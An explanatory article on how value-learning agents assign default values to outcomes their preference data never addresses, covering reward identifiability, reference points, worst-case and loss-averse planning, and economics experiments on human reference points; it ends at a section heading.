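# How a value-learning agent should treat outcomes its preference data never addresses

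## What does preference data leave unsaid?

Value learning is the branch of AI research that studies how an agent can infer what people want from evidence, instead of pursuing a goal that a programmer wrote out in full. This evidence, called preference data, mostly consists of comparisons (a person picks the better of two behaviours), demonstrations (a person carries out the task) and written rewards (an engineer writes a scoring rule). An agent that draws inferences from such data and acts on them is a value learner. Examples include household robots that learn a task by watching it and chat assistants tuned on human ratings.

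People can compare only so many outcomes, so a capable agent will eventually be able to bring about one on which its preference data gives no direct evidence (an unaddressed outcome). Choosing any action means ranking that outcome against the others, so the agent will act as if the outcome had some value, whether a designer chose that value or the software produced it by accident. The problem is to decide what the value should be.

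### How a value learner uses evidence

A value learner tries to recover a reward function, a rule that scores how good each state or outcome is. Researchers usually build this rule as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of the outcome, such as how tidy a room is or how close a robot arm came to a stove. The agent then learns what someone wants by learning the weights.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all such evidence as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison the set has two members. In a demonstration it contains every path the person could have shown, and when an engineer writes a reward function it contains every reward function she could have written, each valued by the behaviour it would produce. If the person's true reward function is $r$, the chance that they pick option $c$ is

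$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

where the sum runs over all the options and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks what they want. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random. The learner begins with a prior, meaning its probabilities over possible reward functions before it has any data. It multiplies the prior probability of each function by the chance which that function gives to the observed choice, then rescales so that everything adds up to one. The result is the posterior, the learner's probabilities after seeing the data.

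Suppose a cleaning robot learned from comparisons between pairs of cleaning runs, where one run left the house tidier and the other finished faster. The house has an aquarium, which no comparison mentions and which every run left untouched. The robot's reward function has three weights, for tidiness, speed and disturbance to the aquarium. The chance that a person prefers one run to another depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the aquarium term, which is the same in both, cancels. A weight that fits an owner who loves her fish therefore predicts the answers exactly as well as one that fits an owner who wants the tank gone. Any number of further comparisons of this sort would leave the robot's belief about the aquarium unchanged from its prior, assuming the prior treats the three weights as independent. Jeon and colleagues illustrate the same effect with two paths across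 a room that both end at the goal. The person's choice between them gives information about the rug on the way but not about the goal.

### Three kinds of gap

The simplest gap is a state the learner has never seen. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. The robot then encounters lava. Alice's training environment had no lava, so a reward function that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour there, and she had no way to notice which one she had written. The paper concludes that a robot should treat a written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, made in a particular setting, rather than as the definition of what she wants. Some unseen states are harmless because they only recombine familiar features. For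 example, a kitchen messier than any in the data still gets a sensible tidiness score. Lava is hard because it introduces a feature whose weight nobody has tested.

A feature can also be in plain view throughout training, as the aquarium is, even though the preference data never addresses it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) has an earlier version of this example, in which a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase on its way. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a real case in which a robot vacuum in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house.

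Then there are outcomes that nobody had conceived of, neither the designer nor the owner nor the agent. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent whose goal is to hold a region at some temperature, defined through the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces its classical physics with a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer assigns a number to anything. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, consider an agent that knows it may be missing something but can't list what. They give it a number $v^*$, its best guess at the value of running into something unforeseeable, and a probability $\xi(a)$ that action $a$ leads there. The value of an action is then

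$$\xi(a)\,v^* + (1-\xi(a)) \times (\text{the value expected from everything the agent does know about}).$$

Suppose the cleaning robot gets a new ultrasonic mop. Based on everything the robot knows, the new mop is worth 6 and the old one 5, but the new one has a 5% chance of causing some effect nobody has thought of, such as vibrations that harm fish. If $v^*$, the value assigned to such an effect, is 0, the new mop scores 5.7 and the robot uses it, but if $v^*$ is −20, the new mop scores 4.7 and the robot keeps the old one. Halpern and colleagues leave $v^*$ for the agent to supply, so the choice of mop depends on the robot's guess.

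These gaps grow with the agent. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had occasion to show it. An agent that only picks the next song needs few such values. One that can cause unprecedented events needs a great many, and by definition there are no past reactions to those events to learn from. (His own remedy is to infer the missing values from other, known ones.)

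### Why silence is not indifference

An agent can reasonably read silence as indifference, but only if the person had some occasion to speak. Listeners often make this kind of inference. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red assumes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. By the same logic, an owner who cared about the aquarium would have mentioned it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who use the apple example, model reward design on this kind of inference. Their lava example illustrates its limit, since Alice had no reason to mention lava when the place she had in mind contained none.

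*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) argues that people forget to state the preferences their surroundings already satisfy. An aquarium owner whose fish are healthy and whose pump is running has nothing to complain about, so the better the aquarium is doing, the less likely it is to appear in the data.

Preference data can also leave out something a person cares about because the person wasn't paying attention to it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person teaching a robot to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a nearby laptop at varying distances, either because the laptop doesn't matter or because they have too much to think about. In the paper's model, each feature has a true weight $\theta_i$ and an attention level $\beta_i$, and only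 the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects what the person does. If the product is near zero, either the weight or the attention could be near zero, and no statistical method can tell which from the demonstrations alone. Standard methods nevertheless treat inconsistent behaviour as evidence of a low weight.

An agent can represent ignorance and indifference as different beliefs. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives its robot a prior that does this. If a feature doesn't matter, its weight is centred on zero with a narrow spread. If a feature matters but the human taught it badly, its weight is also centred on zero, but the distribution is flat, so large positive and large negative values remain plausible. An agent that looks only at the centre will behave identically in the two cases. The distinction helps only if the learner uses the spread, either by asking a question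 or by being careful.

Preference data also leaves out cases where a person prefers neither of two options yet does not find them equally good, and engineers pay less attention to these. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this a preferential gap, and *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) applies a philosophers' test for it to AI. Suppose the owner can't choose between a spotless floor, with the fish in a bucket for the afternoon, and a dusty floor with the fish undisturbed. The robot then offers to wipe the windowsill as well if she picks one of them. If she had been indifferent, this small bonus would decide the matter, so if she still can't choose, she did not find the two options equally good. Most preference data cannot record this because, according to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*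 (2025), the people who collect it generally require an answer and offer no way to reply that the options don't compare. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), the statistician Leonard Savage struggled in 1954 to separate indifference from the lack of any preference, and settled for the relation "is not preferred to", which covers both.

### Three defaults for the aquarium

Until evidence arrives, the robot needs a default value, which is the number it acts on for an outcome the data doesn't address. A reference point is the level that counts as zero, so that outcomes above it are gains and outcomes below it are losses. Moving the reference point relabels every outcome, while changing a default value affects only the outcomes the data left out. The two are easy to confuse because people often set a default value by referring to a reference point, as in "treat it as no better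 or worse than what we have now". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write, "Rewards need a reference point," and their candidates include the robot's initial state and the average conditions of the training environment.

Suppose the cleaning robot scores its options on tidiness and speed alone. Skipping the cleaning scores 0, and cleaning around the aquarium stand scores 8. Dragging the stand out to clean behind it scores 10, but requires unplugging the pump.

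The status quo default is to avoid changing what the data does not mention. Change can be measured against the present state or against the state that would exist had the agent not acted. Under either version, the robot leaves the pump alone and takes its 8 points. The versions differ on changes the robot does not cause. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that an agent which guards the present state will resist every other source of change, so under the first version the robot would have a reason to stop the algae growing and to stop the owner rearranging the plants. The second version uses what *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) calls an "inaction" baseline, which gives the robot no reason to stop algae that would have grown anyway. Neither version gives it a reason to top up a tank that was already half empty when it arrived.

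The expectation default measures unaddressed outcomes against an expected level, but "expected" is ambiguous. It can mean what people anticipated. The owner anticipated coming home to a running pump, so unplugging it falls short. If she also anticipated that the robot would top up the tank, then leaving the tank half empty falls short too, even though it changes nothing. Jeon and colleagues use this sense when they interpret a punishment as a sign that the robot did worse than the person expected.

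"Expectation" can also mean the average under the learner's own uncertainty, which may be unrelated to the owner's state of mind. The robot's choice then depends entirely on its prior. If it thinks disturbing the aquarium is equally likely to be worth +40 or −40, the average is 0, the total stays at 10 and the robot pulls the plug. If it gives 90% probability to −40 and 10% to 0, the average is −36, the total falls to −26 and the robot leaves the plug in.

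The neutral default is to treat silence as indifference and give unmentioned features no weight, so the robot drags out the stand for two extra points. "Neutral" can also mean giving the whole unaddressed outcome a value of zero. On the scale above, that would protect the aquarium, because 0 is less than the 8 points for cleaning around the stand. But if the engineer had counted from an ideal cleaning run worth 12, skipping the cleaning would score −12 and cleaning around the stand −4, so a value of zero would make unplugging the pump the best option. Unlike giving the feature no weight, giving the outcome a value of zero has an effect that depends on where the scale's zero sits.

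The average value a learner computes over possible preferences can be far from the value of what would happen without the learner. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a small example, a 48-by-48 grid in which a designer wants the world's state to be near one randomly placed square and far from another. A human has already moved the state somewhere fairly good and continues to improve it. If no agent is deployed, the expected value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from the improvements still to come. The paper calls this the baseline value and uses it as the threshold between benefit and harm. Averaged over everything the designer might want, however, each square is worth exactly 0, and so is any course of events unconnected with her preferences. The uncertainty in the model is the designer's, before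 she has worked out how to specify her goal, but a learner that started from the same prior and ignored what the human had done would compute the same average. An outcome worth 3 is a gain measured against that average and a loss of nearly 5 measured against the baseline.

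## When does the choice of zero change what an agent does?

The choice of zero determines whether an outcome counts as a gain or a loss, but it need not change what an agent does. Adding 10 to every score leaves the best option unchanged, so an agent that maximises its average score over plans of equal length can put its zero anywhere. The choice matters when plans differ in length, when the agent guards against the worst case, or when it weighs losses more heavily than gains. Preference data rarely settles where zero should go because of how learners interpret comparisons.

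### What comparisons leave undetermined

Learners that use comparisons mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. It is the choice formula from the previous section with two options and $\beta = 1$, so the probability that a person prefers A to B is

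$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\sigma$, the logistic function, turns any difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from a simple picture of choice, in which a person perceives each option's reward with some random error and picks whichever looks better. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the formula follows exactly.

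Suppose scores of 1, 3 and 4 fit an owner's comparisons of three cleaning runs. Scores of 101, 103 and 104 fit equally well, since $(r(A)+c) - (r(B)+c) = r(A) - r(B)$ for any constant $c$, and more comparisons would not distinguish the two sets. To get a single answer, statisticians impose a convention, such as making the scores sum to zero or giving one item a score of 0. Zeng and colleagues state a version suited to value learning, in which only one reward function fits the data best if the learner already knows the reward of one reference action. If "do nothing" scores 0, every other action's score is how much better or worse it is than doing nothing.

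Setting "do nothing" to 0 fixes the free constant only for outcomes that some chain of comparisons links to "do nothing". If no comparison links two groups of outcomes, each group keeps its own free constant. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset that compares poems only with poems, which leaves open how any poem ranks against a piece of code. An unaddressed outcome that appears in no comparison is a group of one, so setting "do nothing" to 0 does not determine its score.

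A learner can get the levels of rewards wrong even when it gets the differences between actions right. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) considers an engine with low or high mileage, which an operator can keep or replace. Keeping it is worth 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, and replacing it is worth −0.5 either way. Rawat then recovers these rewards with the formula behind direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on comparisons without a separate reward model. The recovered gap between keeping and replacing is correct at both low mileage (1.5) and high mileage (0.7). But keeping the engine scores 0.24 at low mileage and 0.30 at high mileage, so a high-mileage engine looks better than a low-mileage one. A reference action would fix this only if the learner knew that action's reward in both states.

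Preference data also leaves the scale of the scores undetermined. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) points out that multiplying the reward weights and the randomness of the person's choices by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged. The scale matters less here than the zero, because doubling every score never changes which option scores highest on average.

In practice, software often sets the score of an outcome the data never address. The usual fitting method would give an infinite score to an outcome that wins every comparison, and one remedy Fang and colleagues mention is a penalty on large scores. This penalty also keeps the score of an outcome that nobody has compared with anything at 0, because no data pulls it away. Since the same penalty centres the compared outcomes on 0, the learner treats the unknown outcome as exactly average, although nobody decided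 that it should. A neural reward model, which scores an answer from its text, will instead give an unfamiliar answer whatever score its training happens to imply.

### Plans of equal length

Suppose every plan takes $H$ steps and someone adds $c$ to the reward at each step. The expected total of any plan becomes

$$E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}(r_t + c)\Big] = E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\Big] + cH.$$

The extra $cH$ is the same for every plan, so the best plan stays the best.

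This case covers much of the training of chat assistants. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) notes that the standard methods treat each reply as a separate decision with a single score, so $H$ is 1. Adding 1,000 points to the reward model's score for every answer would, in principle, produce the same assistant.

The proof requires the constant to be added to every outcome, though, and a default value of 0 does not change when the other scores do, as in the aquarium example. Rawat returns to the engine example with an agent that learns from a log of past decisions and their numerical rewards. The log contains no case of replacing the engine at high mileage. The true value of replacing it is 4.31, slightly more than the 4.08 for keeping it, but a standard algorithm with a small penalty on large values leaves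 the missing option at 0. The learned value of keeping the engine is 2.0, so the agent keeps an engine that it should replace. If the rewards had been shifted down enough to make that learned value negative, the same default would have made the agent replace the engine.

### Episodes that can end

Many tasks end when the agent reaches its goal. Suppose a robot gets a prize of 5 for reaching a goal and can take a route of 2 steps or one of 10. With a reward of −1 per step, the short route is worth 5 − 2 = 3 and the long one 5 − 10 = −5. With +1 per step, the short route is worth 7 and the long one 15. Adding the same constant, 2, to the reward for every step therefore makes the robot switch from the short route to the long one. With +1 per step and no limit on the number of steps, it would never go to the goal.

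Comparisons between whole routes could reveal which function is right, but researchers usually show people clips of equal length. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out that the constant then adds the same amount to both clips and cancels. That reasoning assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards it contains. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge it by regret, which is how far it falls short of the best available behaviour. If so, someone who prefers a clip of the robot approaching the goal to an equally long clip of it moving away reveals that reaching the goal is better than wandering. They also prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind would recover the right behaviour, and their model predicted real people's choices better than the standard one did. But the proof assumes that the data include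 every possible pair of clips, so it doesn't cover outcomes that nobody has seen.

For learners that keep the standard assumption, the paper suggests a stopgap, which is to set the reward for the time after the task ends to 0 and include clips that run past the end. Without this stopgap, the standard method did much worse on comparisons from real people. Setting the reward to 0 still assumes that those people place no value on the time afterwards, but that time is worth more than 0 if finishing early frees the robot for other useful work.

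In the 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues worked out how the constant affects an agent's behavior. If the agent can return to where it started with a positive total, it will circle forever. If every loop loses points, it will end the task, even when it should continue. They compared this agent with one that simply takes the highest-scoring action at each step, which the constant doesn't affect. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those, whether the best loop's total was positive or negative predicted which agent would do better. The researchers had derived the rule from the same 90 small grid worlds, so this result is weaker evidence than a fresh test would be, but the arithmetic behind the rule is hard to dispute.

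Agents that learn from demonstrations have the same problem. In adversarial imitation learning, a network called the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that a move came from the expert rather than the agent, and the agent earns rewards for moves that look like the expert's. A common reward is $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that these methods implicitly assign a reward of 0 to everything after an episode ends. With this reward, carrying on is therefore never worse than stopping, whatever the expert did.

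In their example, the expert goes from a start to a midpoint and then to a goal. Suppose the agent goes from the midpoint back to the start once before continuing to the goal. The move from start to midpoint makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the agent's, so $D$ is 1/2 and the reward is about 0.69. The final move makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the agent's, so $D$ is 2/3 and the reward is about 1.10. Going back earns 0, because the expert never does it. If each step's reward counts for 1% less than the one before, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The detour would earn less than the expert's route only if the reward for the first move were less than about 2% of the reward for the final one.

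*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this tendency survival bias. Its opposite, termination bias, comes from using $\log D$ as the reward, which is never positive and so penalizes every further step.

Survival bias can make an agent appear skilled. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to stay upright, with no demonstrations and a discriminator stuck at $D = 0.5$, so that every step earned the same positive reward. The agent reached about a third of the expert's score and outscored an agent that directly copied the expert's actions. The bias did harm when a simulated robot arm had to reach a block in as few steps as possible. With the reward $-\log(1-D)$, the arm completely failed to learn the task from 600 human demonstrations.

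Demonstrations stop when the task does, so whatever comes afterwards is an unaddressed outcome, and its value defaults to 0. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* collects evidence about that outcome by adding an explicit "episode over" state to the records of both the expert and the agent. The discriminator then learns a reward for that state as it does for any other. With this change, the arm quickly learned to imitate people. The 2020 paper found that the change can hinder learning in tasks that can end in several ways, only some of them successful, and that its own version needed more data than the original method.

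### Worst-case planning

Worst-case planning means choosing the plan with the highest value under the least favourable reward function the learner still considers plausible. Suppose a learner has two equally likely candidate utilities and can either stay put or try something new. The lower half of the table adds 20 to every score under the second utility.

| Option | First utility | Second utility | Worst case | Average |
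|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New | 10 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| Stay (20 added) | 0 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| New (20 added) | 10 | 18 | 10 | 14 |

On the original scores, the worst-case planner stays, because the worst score for staying is 0 and the worst score for the new option is −2. After 20 points are added to both options under the second utility, the planner picks the new option, because its worst score is now 10 and the worst score for staying is still 0. Staying still scores 2 points higher than the new option under the second utility, which fits any set of comparisons as well as it did before. An agent that maximises the average picks the new option both times, by the same margin of 4.

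Each candidate utility has its own free constant. If the planner averages over the candidates, adding $c_i$ to each candidate with probability $p_i$ adds $\sum_i p_i c_i$ to every option, so the ranking doesn't change. If the planner takes the minimum instead, adding different constants to different candidates can change the ranking. The extra 20 points raise the second utility so high that it is never the minimum, so the planner in effect ignores it. Adding 20 to both utilities would have changed nothing, so the problem is where the candidates' zeros sit relative to each other.

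Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a planner of this kind in their Lavaland experiments. They explain that when one of two actions scores 0 under every candidate, the planner picks it unless the other scores higher under all of them. In the table's upper half, "stay" scores 0 under both utilities, so the planner picks it. If "new" scored 0 under both instead, "stay" would score −10 and 2, and the planner would pick "new". So when the candidates disagree about which of two options is better, the planner picks whichever one is set to zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider it clearly undesirable for the choice to depend on an arbitrary encoding.

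A rule for placing the zero removes the arbitrariness, but different rules can still lead to different actions. One rule in the paper gives the initial state the same score under every candidate. If that state is "stay", the planner stays, and an extra 20 points under the second utility makes no difference because the rule subtracts them again. Another rule compares each path with all the paths available, by subtracting from candidate $i$ the quantity

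$$c_i = \log \sum_{\text{paths}} \exp(\text{score under } i).$$

In the example, $c_1$ is about 10 and $c_2$ about 0.13. "Stay" then scores −10 and −0.13, "new" scores roughly 0 and −2.13, and the planner picks "new". An extra 20 points again makes no difference. Both rules are consistent, and the comparisons favour neither.

### Loss-averse evaluation

The choice of zero affects what an agent does if it weighs losses more heavily than gains, even when it has a single utility function and makes no allowance for the worst case. Prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choice, describes people this way. Suppose the agent counts every point of loss double. A new option has an even chance of being 10 points better than staying put or 6 points worse, so it is 2 points better on average.

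With zero at "stay", the new option gives either a gain of 10 or a loss of 6, which counts as −12. The average is −1, and staying scores 0, so the agent stays. If zero moves down 6 points, to the worst result the new option can produce, staying becomes a gain of 6 and the new option gives 16 or 0. The average is 8, so the agent takes the new option. If zero instead moves up to 10 points above staying, staying becomes a loss of 10, which counts as −20. The new option then gives either 0 or a loss of 16, which counts as −32. The average is −16, so the agent again takes the new option. With these numbers, the agent declines the new option only when zero is less than 2 points from staying.

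Loss aversion therefore does not always make an agent cautious. If every possible result lies on the same side of zero, the agent weighs them all equally and chooses the option with the highest average value, as it would without loss aversion. A designer who uses loss aversion to make an agent careful will succeed only if zero is close to the value of the option that is supposed to be safe.

Something close to this already happens in language model training. Rawat describes KTO, a training method that replaces pairwise comparisons with a prospect-theory-style objective for desirable and undesirable outputs. A person can say which of two outputs is better without a reference level, but needs one to call an output desirable.

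## Which reference points do people use?

Loss aversion has no definite effect until a reference point separates gains from losses, and prospect theory doesn't specify that point. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020), in *Searching for the Reference Point*, quote the economist Harry Markowitz, who faced the same problem in 1952, before prospect theory existed. He measured gains and losses from a person's "customary wealth" but admitted that he had no formula for it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who created prospect theory, wrote in 1991 that the reference point is usually a person's current position, but that aspirations, expectations, norms and comparisons with other people can also shift it. With so many possible reference points, a researcher can explain almost any choice by picking one after the fact.

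Economists have therefore tried to find out which one people use. Three candidates get most of the attention: the status quo, what the person expected, and the security level, which is the best result a person can be sure of getting. (Whether a machine should imitate people in this is a separate matter.)

### One gamble under two theories

Prospect theory values an outcome $x$ by its distance from a reference point $r$. In a common version,

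$$U(x) = \begin{cases} (x-r)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge r \\ -\lambda\,(r-x)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x < r \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is loss aversion. An $\alpha$ below 1 means that the first 10 points of a gain or loss matter more than the next 10. The theory also bends probabilities, because people tend to give small chances too much weight and middling or large ones too little. To keep the arithmetic simple, the examples here use $\alpha = 1$, leave probabilities alone and count each loss double ($\lambda = 2$).

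Prospect theory is compatible with either choice between a sure 40 and a 50% chance of 100 (otherwise 0), depending on the person's reference point. Suppose losses count twice as much as gains. If her reference point is 0, the gamble offers only a possible gain and is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, so she prefers it to the sure 40. If she treats the 40 as already hers, her reference point is 40. The gamble then offers a gain of 60 or a loss of 40 and is worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 2 × 40 = −10. Keeping the 40 is worth 0, so she keeps it.

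In 2006 the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed a way to fix $r$: it is what the person recently expected to get. In their model, the utility of getting $c$ when one expected $r$ is

$$u(c \mid r) = m(c) + \mu\big(m(c) - m(r)\big), \qquad \mu(z) = \begin{cases} \eta z & \text{if } z \ge 0 \\ \eta\lambda z & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $m$ is what the outcome is worth in itself, $\mu$ adds the pleasure or pain of the comparison, and $\eta$ sets how much the comparison counts. "Expected" here means what the person anticipated. People often anticipate several possibilities, so the model compares every outcome that might occur with every outcome the person thought might occur, and weights each pair by its probability.

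Suppose she has committed herself to the same gamble, so that the gamble is what she expects, and set $\eta = 1$ and $m(x) = x$. There are four equally likely pairs. In two of them the result matches the comparison, so there is neither gain nor loss. In one she has 100 and compares it with 0, a gain of 100. In the last she has 0 and compares it with 100, a loss that counts as 200. The total is

$$50 + 0.25 \times 100 - 0.25 \times 200 = 25.$$

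A sure 40 that she expected is worth 40, so she takes it, as she did when the sure 40 was her reference point. That choice fits both theories, but they make different predictions if the sure amount is 30. With 30 as her reference point, the gamble scores 0.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 2 × 30 = 5, so she gambles. Under Kőszegi and Rabin's model, she takes the sure 30 because the gamble is worth only 25. To identify someone's reference point, an experimenter needs many choices for which the theories make different predictions.

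### Seventy choices in Moldova

Baillon and colleagues gave 139 students and employees of the Technical University of Moldova 70 such choices each, all between two options with one to four possible sums of money. Each person had a one-in-three chance of playing one of their choices for real. Those who did won 330 lei on average, more than half an average week's pay, and two of them won about 600 lei, about a full week's pay.

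The experimenters compared six rules for setting the reference point, which they illustrated with a choice between two gambles. One gives a 50% chance of 100 and otherwise 0, and the other gives a 25% chance of 75 and otherwise 25. Under the status quo rule, the reference point is 0, the money the person had before choosing. Under MaxMin, or the security level, it is the higher of the two worst results, which is 25. Under MinMax, a bolder rule, it is the lower of the two best results, which is 75. A fourth rule uses the most likely single outcome. The last two rules are based on expectations and give each gamble its own reference point, either its average or, as in the calculation above, the whole gamble.

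To compare the rules fairly, the experimenters used the same formula for each, adding the plain value of the money to prospect theory's value, and varied only the reference point. They used a computer search to pick questions that overlapped as little as possible. They estimated each person's rule, loss aversion and other parameters together, using a statistical model that assumes people resemble one another to some degree. This assumption keeps a few erratic answers from producing an extreme estimate.

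*How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) later classified the same 139 people by another method, choosing for each person the rule that fitted best after a penalty for extra parameters. The two sets of shares look like this:

| Rule | Zero in the example | 2020 estimate | 2026 reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 30% | 17% |
| Security level (MaxMin) | 25 | 30% | 22% |
| The gamble itself | all of the gamble's outcomes | 20% | 26% |
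| MinMax | 75 | 10% | 12% |
| Expected value | 50 for one, 37.5 for the other | 6% | 14% |
| Likeliest outcome | 25 | 1% | 11% |

In the original analysis, the status quo and the security level were much more common reference points than the others. Their lead was larger among the 107 people whom the model could assign to one rule with at least 50% probability, about 70% of whom used one of the two. The six rules also predicted around 70% of the choices that the experimenters had held back. People who saw the same question twice gave the same answer only 68.7% of the time, so there was little room for better predictions.

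The security level also has some support from outside the experiment. Baillon and colleagues cite a medical study in which people thought aloud while choosing between a guaranteed number of years of life and a gamble on more or fewer. People most often took the guaranteed number as their starting point and described the gamble's possible outcomes as years gained or lost.

The ranking is less certain than it appears in the 2020 paper. In the reanalysis, the gamble itself ranks first, and the two expectation-based rules have a combined share of 40%, compared with 26% in the original. Baillon and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in their own checks. When they removed probability weighting from the two expectation-based rules, the share for the gamble itself fell to 10% and the share for the security level rose to 44%. Still, the same three rules lead in both the original analysis and the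 reanalysis, and no single rule describes even a third of the people in either.

The typical loss aversion was 2.34, so a loss weighed a little more than twice as much as an equal gain. Among people who clearly used the security level, the median was 2.24. MinMax users, whose high reference point leads them to see nearly all outcomes as losses, were the least loss averse. Their median was 0.50, so they gave gains twice the weight of losses.

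The 30% of people who used the status quo as their reference point treated all the money on offer as a gain, but this doesn't show that they would leave an unfamiliar thing alone. Everyone received a participation fee of 50 lei, and every option paid something on top. Someone who counted from the fee could not lose, so loss aversion never affected her choices. She was not resisting change or protecting what she had. The experiment also listed every outcome with its probability, which was never less than 5%. Baillon and colleagues say it is unclear whether the security level would do as well if the worst outcome were very unlikely, as it often is with serious risks.

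### The quarrel over expectations

Kőszegi and Rabin's model became the standard one in applied economics, partly because it seemed able to explain the endowment effect, people's reluctance to part with something they have just received. In a 1989 experiment by Jack Knetsch, people given a mug or a chocolate bar were at least eight times as likely to keep it as to swap it for the other. Someone who expects to go home with her mug feels its loss if she swaps. With $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 3$, the model predicts that she will keep the mug even if it is worth only a little more than half as much to her as the alternative.

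The status quo explains this equally well, since the mug is also what she has. To separate the two, experimenters hold ownership fixed and vary what people expect. Keith Ericson and Andreas Fuster gave each of 45 people a mug, then flipped a coin in front of each person to set their chance of being allowed to swap it for a pen at either 10% or 90%. Everyone owned a mug, but only the 10% group had good reason to expect to keep it. Heffetz (2018) reports in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?* that 77% of the 10% group chose to keep the mug, compared with 43% of the 90% group. That difference is hard to explain if the reference point is simply what people own.

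Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, removed ownership altogether. Each of 102 people sat in front of a mug and a pen and tossed a coin that assigned them one of the two items. In one group, people had a 99% chance of getting the assigned item and a 1% chance of being allowed to choose. In the other group the odds were reversed. On a quiz that checked their understanding, 92% answered correctly at the first attempt. If expectations set the reference point, the coin should have influenced people much more in the first group, who were almost certain to get what it assigned.

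The coin flip did not have a larger effect in the group with strong expectations. Over both groups, 80% of people assigned a mug chose the mug, against 67% of those assigned a pen, but the difference was 8 points in the group with strong expectations and 17 points in the group with weak ones. A second experiment with 434 people found no strong effect of either the coin or the expectations. In later versions, Heffetz and List brought ownership back and used Ericson and Fuster's odds, with a sample that eventually reached 560. The difference still tended to go slightly in the direction opposite to the prediction, and their margins of error rule out an effect as large as 34 points.

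Heffetz's explanation, which he credits to an email from Kahneman, is that a probability has to sink in before it can act as a reference point, and that reading it may not be enough. Ericson and Fuster had shown the odds as pictures and had an experimenter read the instructions aloud, while Heffetz and List had used text alone. So Heffetz had people roll a die 18 times and colour a square blue for each four and red for everything else, which let them see what a one-in-six chance looks like. In two experiments with 480 people altogether, this moved choices in the direction that Kőszegi and Rabin predict. In two further experiments, with 127 and 120 people, trying to make the odds sink in made no significant difference to how hard people worked for pay. The hypothesis is plausible, but it also lets defenders of the theory dismiss any failed test by saying that the expectation had not sunk in.

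Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2025), in *Varying reference-point salience*, found compatible evidence outside the laboratory. They compared professionals in contests who were just above or just below a relevant threshold. Those with positive expectations outperformed those with negative ones, but only when the threshold was clearly visible.

Experiments in which people put a price on an object have not settled the question either. Smith (2018), in *Lagged Beliefs and Reference-Dependent Utility*, used a lottery to shift people's expectations and found no effect on how they valued the object. Rutledge, Alladi and Cheung (2022), in *Price Expectations and Reference-Dependent Preferences*, gave people a mug and a 90% chance of having to sell it, for either 10 cents or 6 Australian dollars. Someone who expects 6 dollars should mind going without the money more than someone who expects 10 cents,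 and so ask less for the mug in the remaining 10% of cases. Asking prices were lower by 0.79 to 2.06 dollars, depending on the analysis, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accounting for each person's measured loss aversion did not consistently strengthen the result.

In 2016, Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated a pricing experiment of Ericson and Fuster's with a larger sample, but accounts of its result differ. Heffetz reports it as just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.055), whereas Rutledge and colleagues report it as highly significant (p = 0.005).

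### People who prefer the chance of a gain

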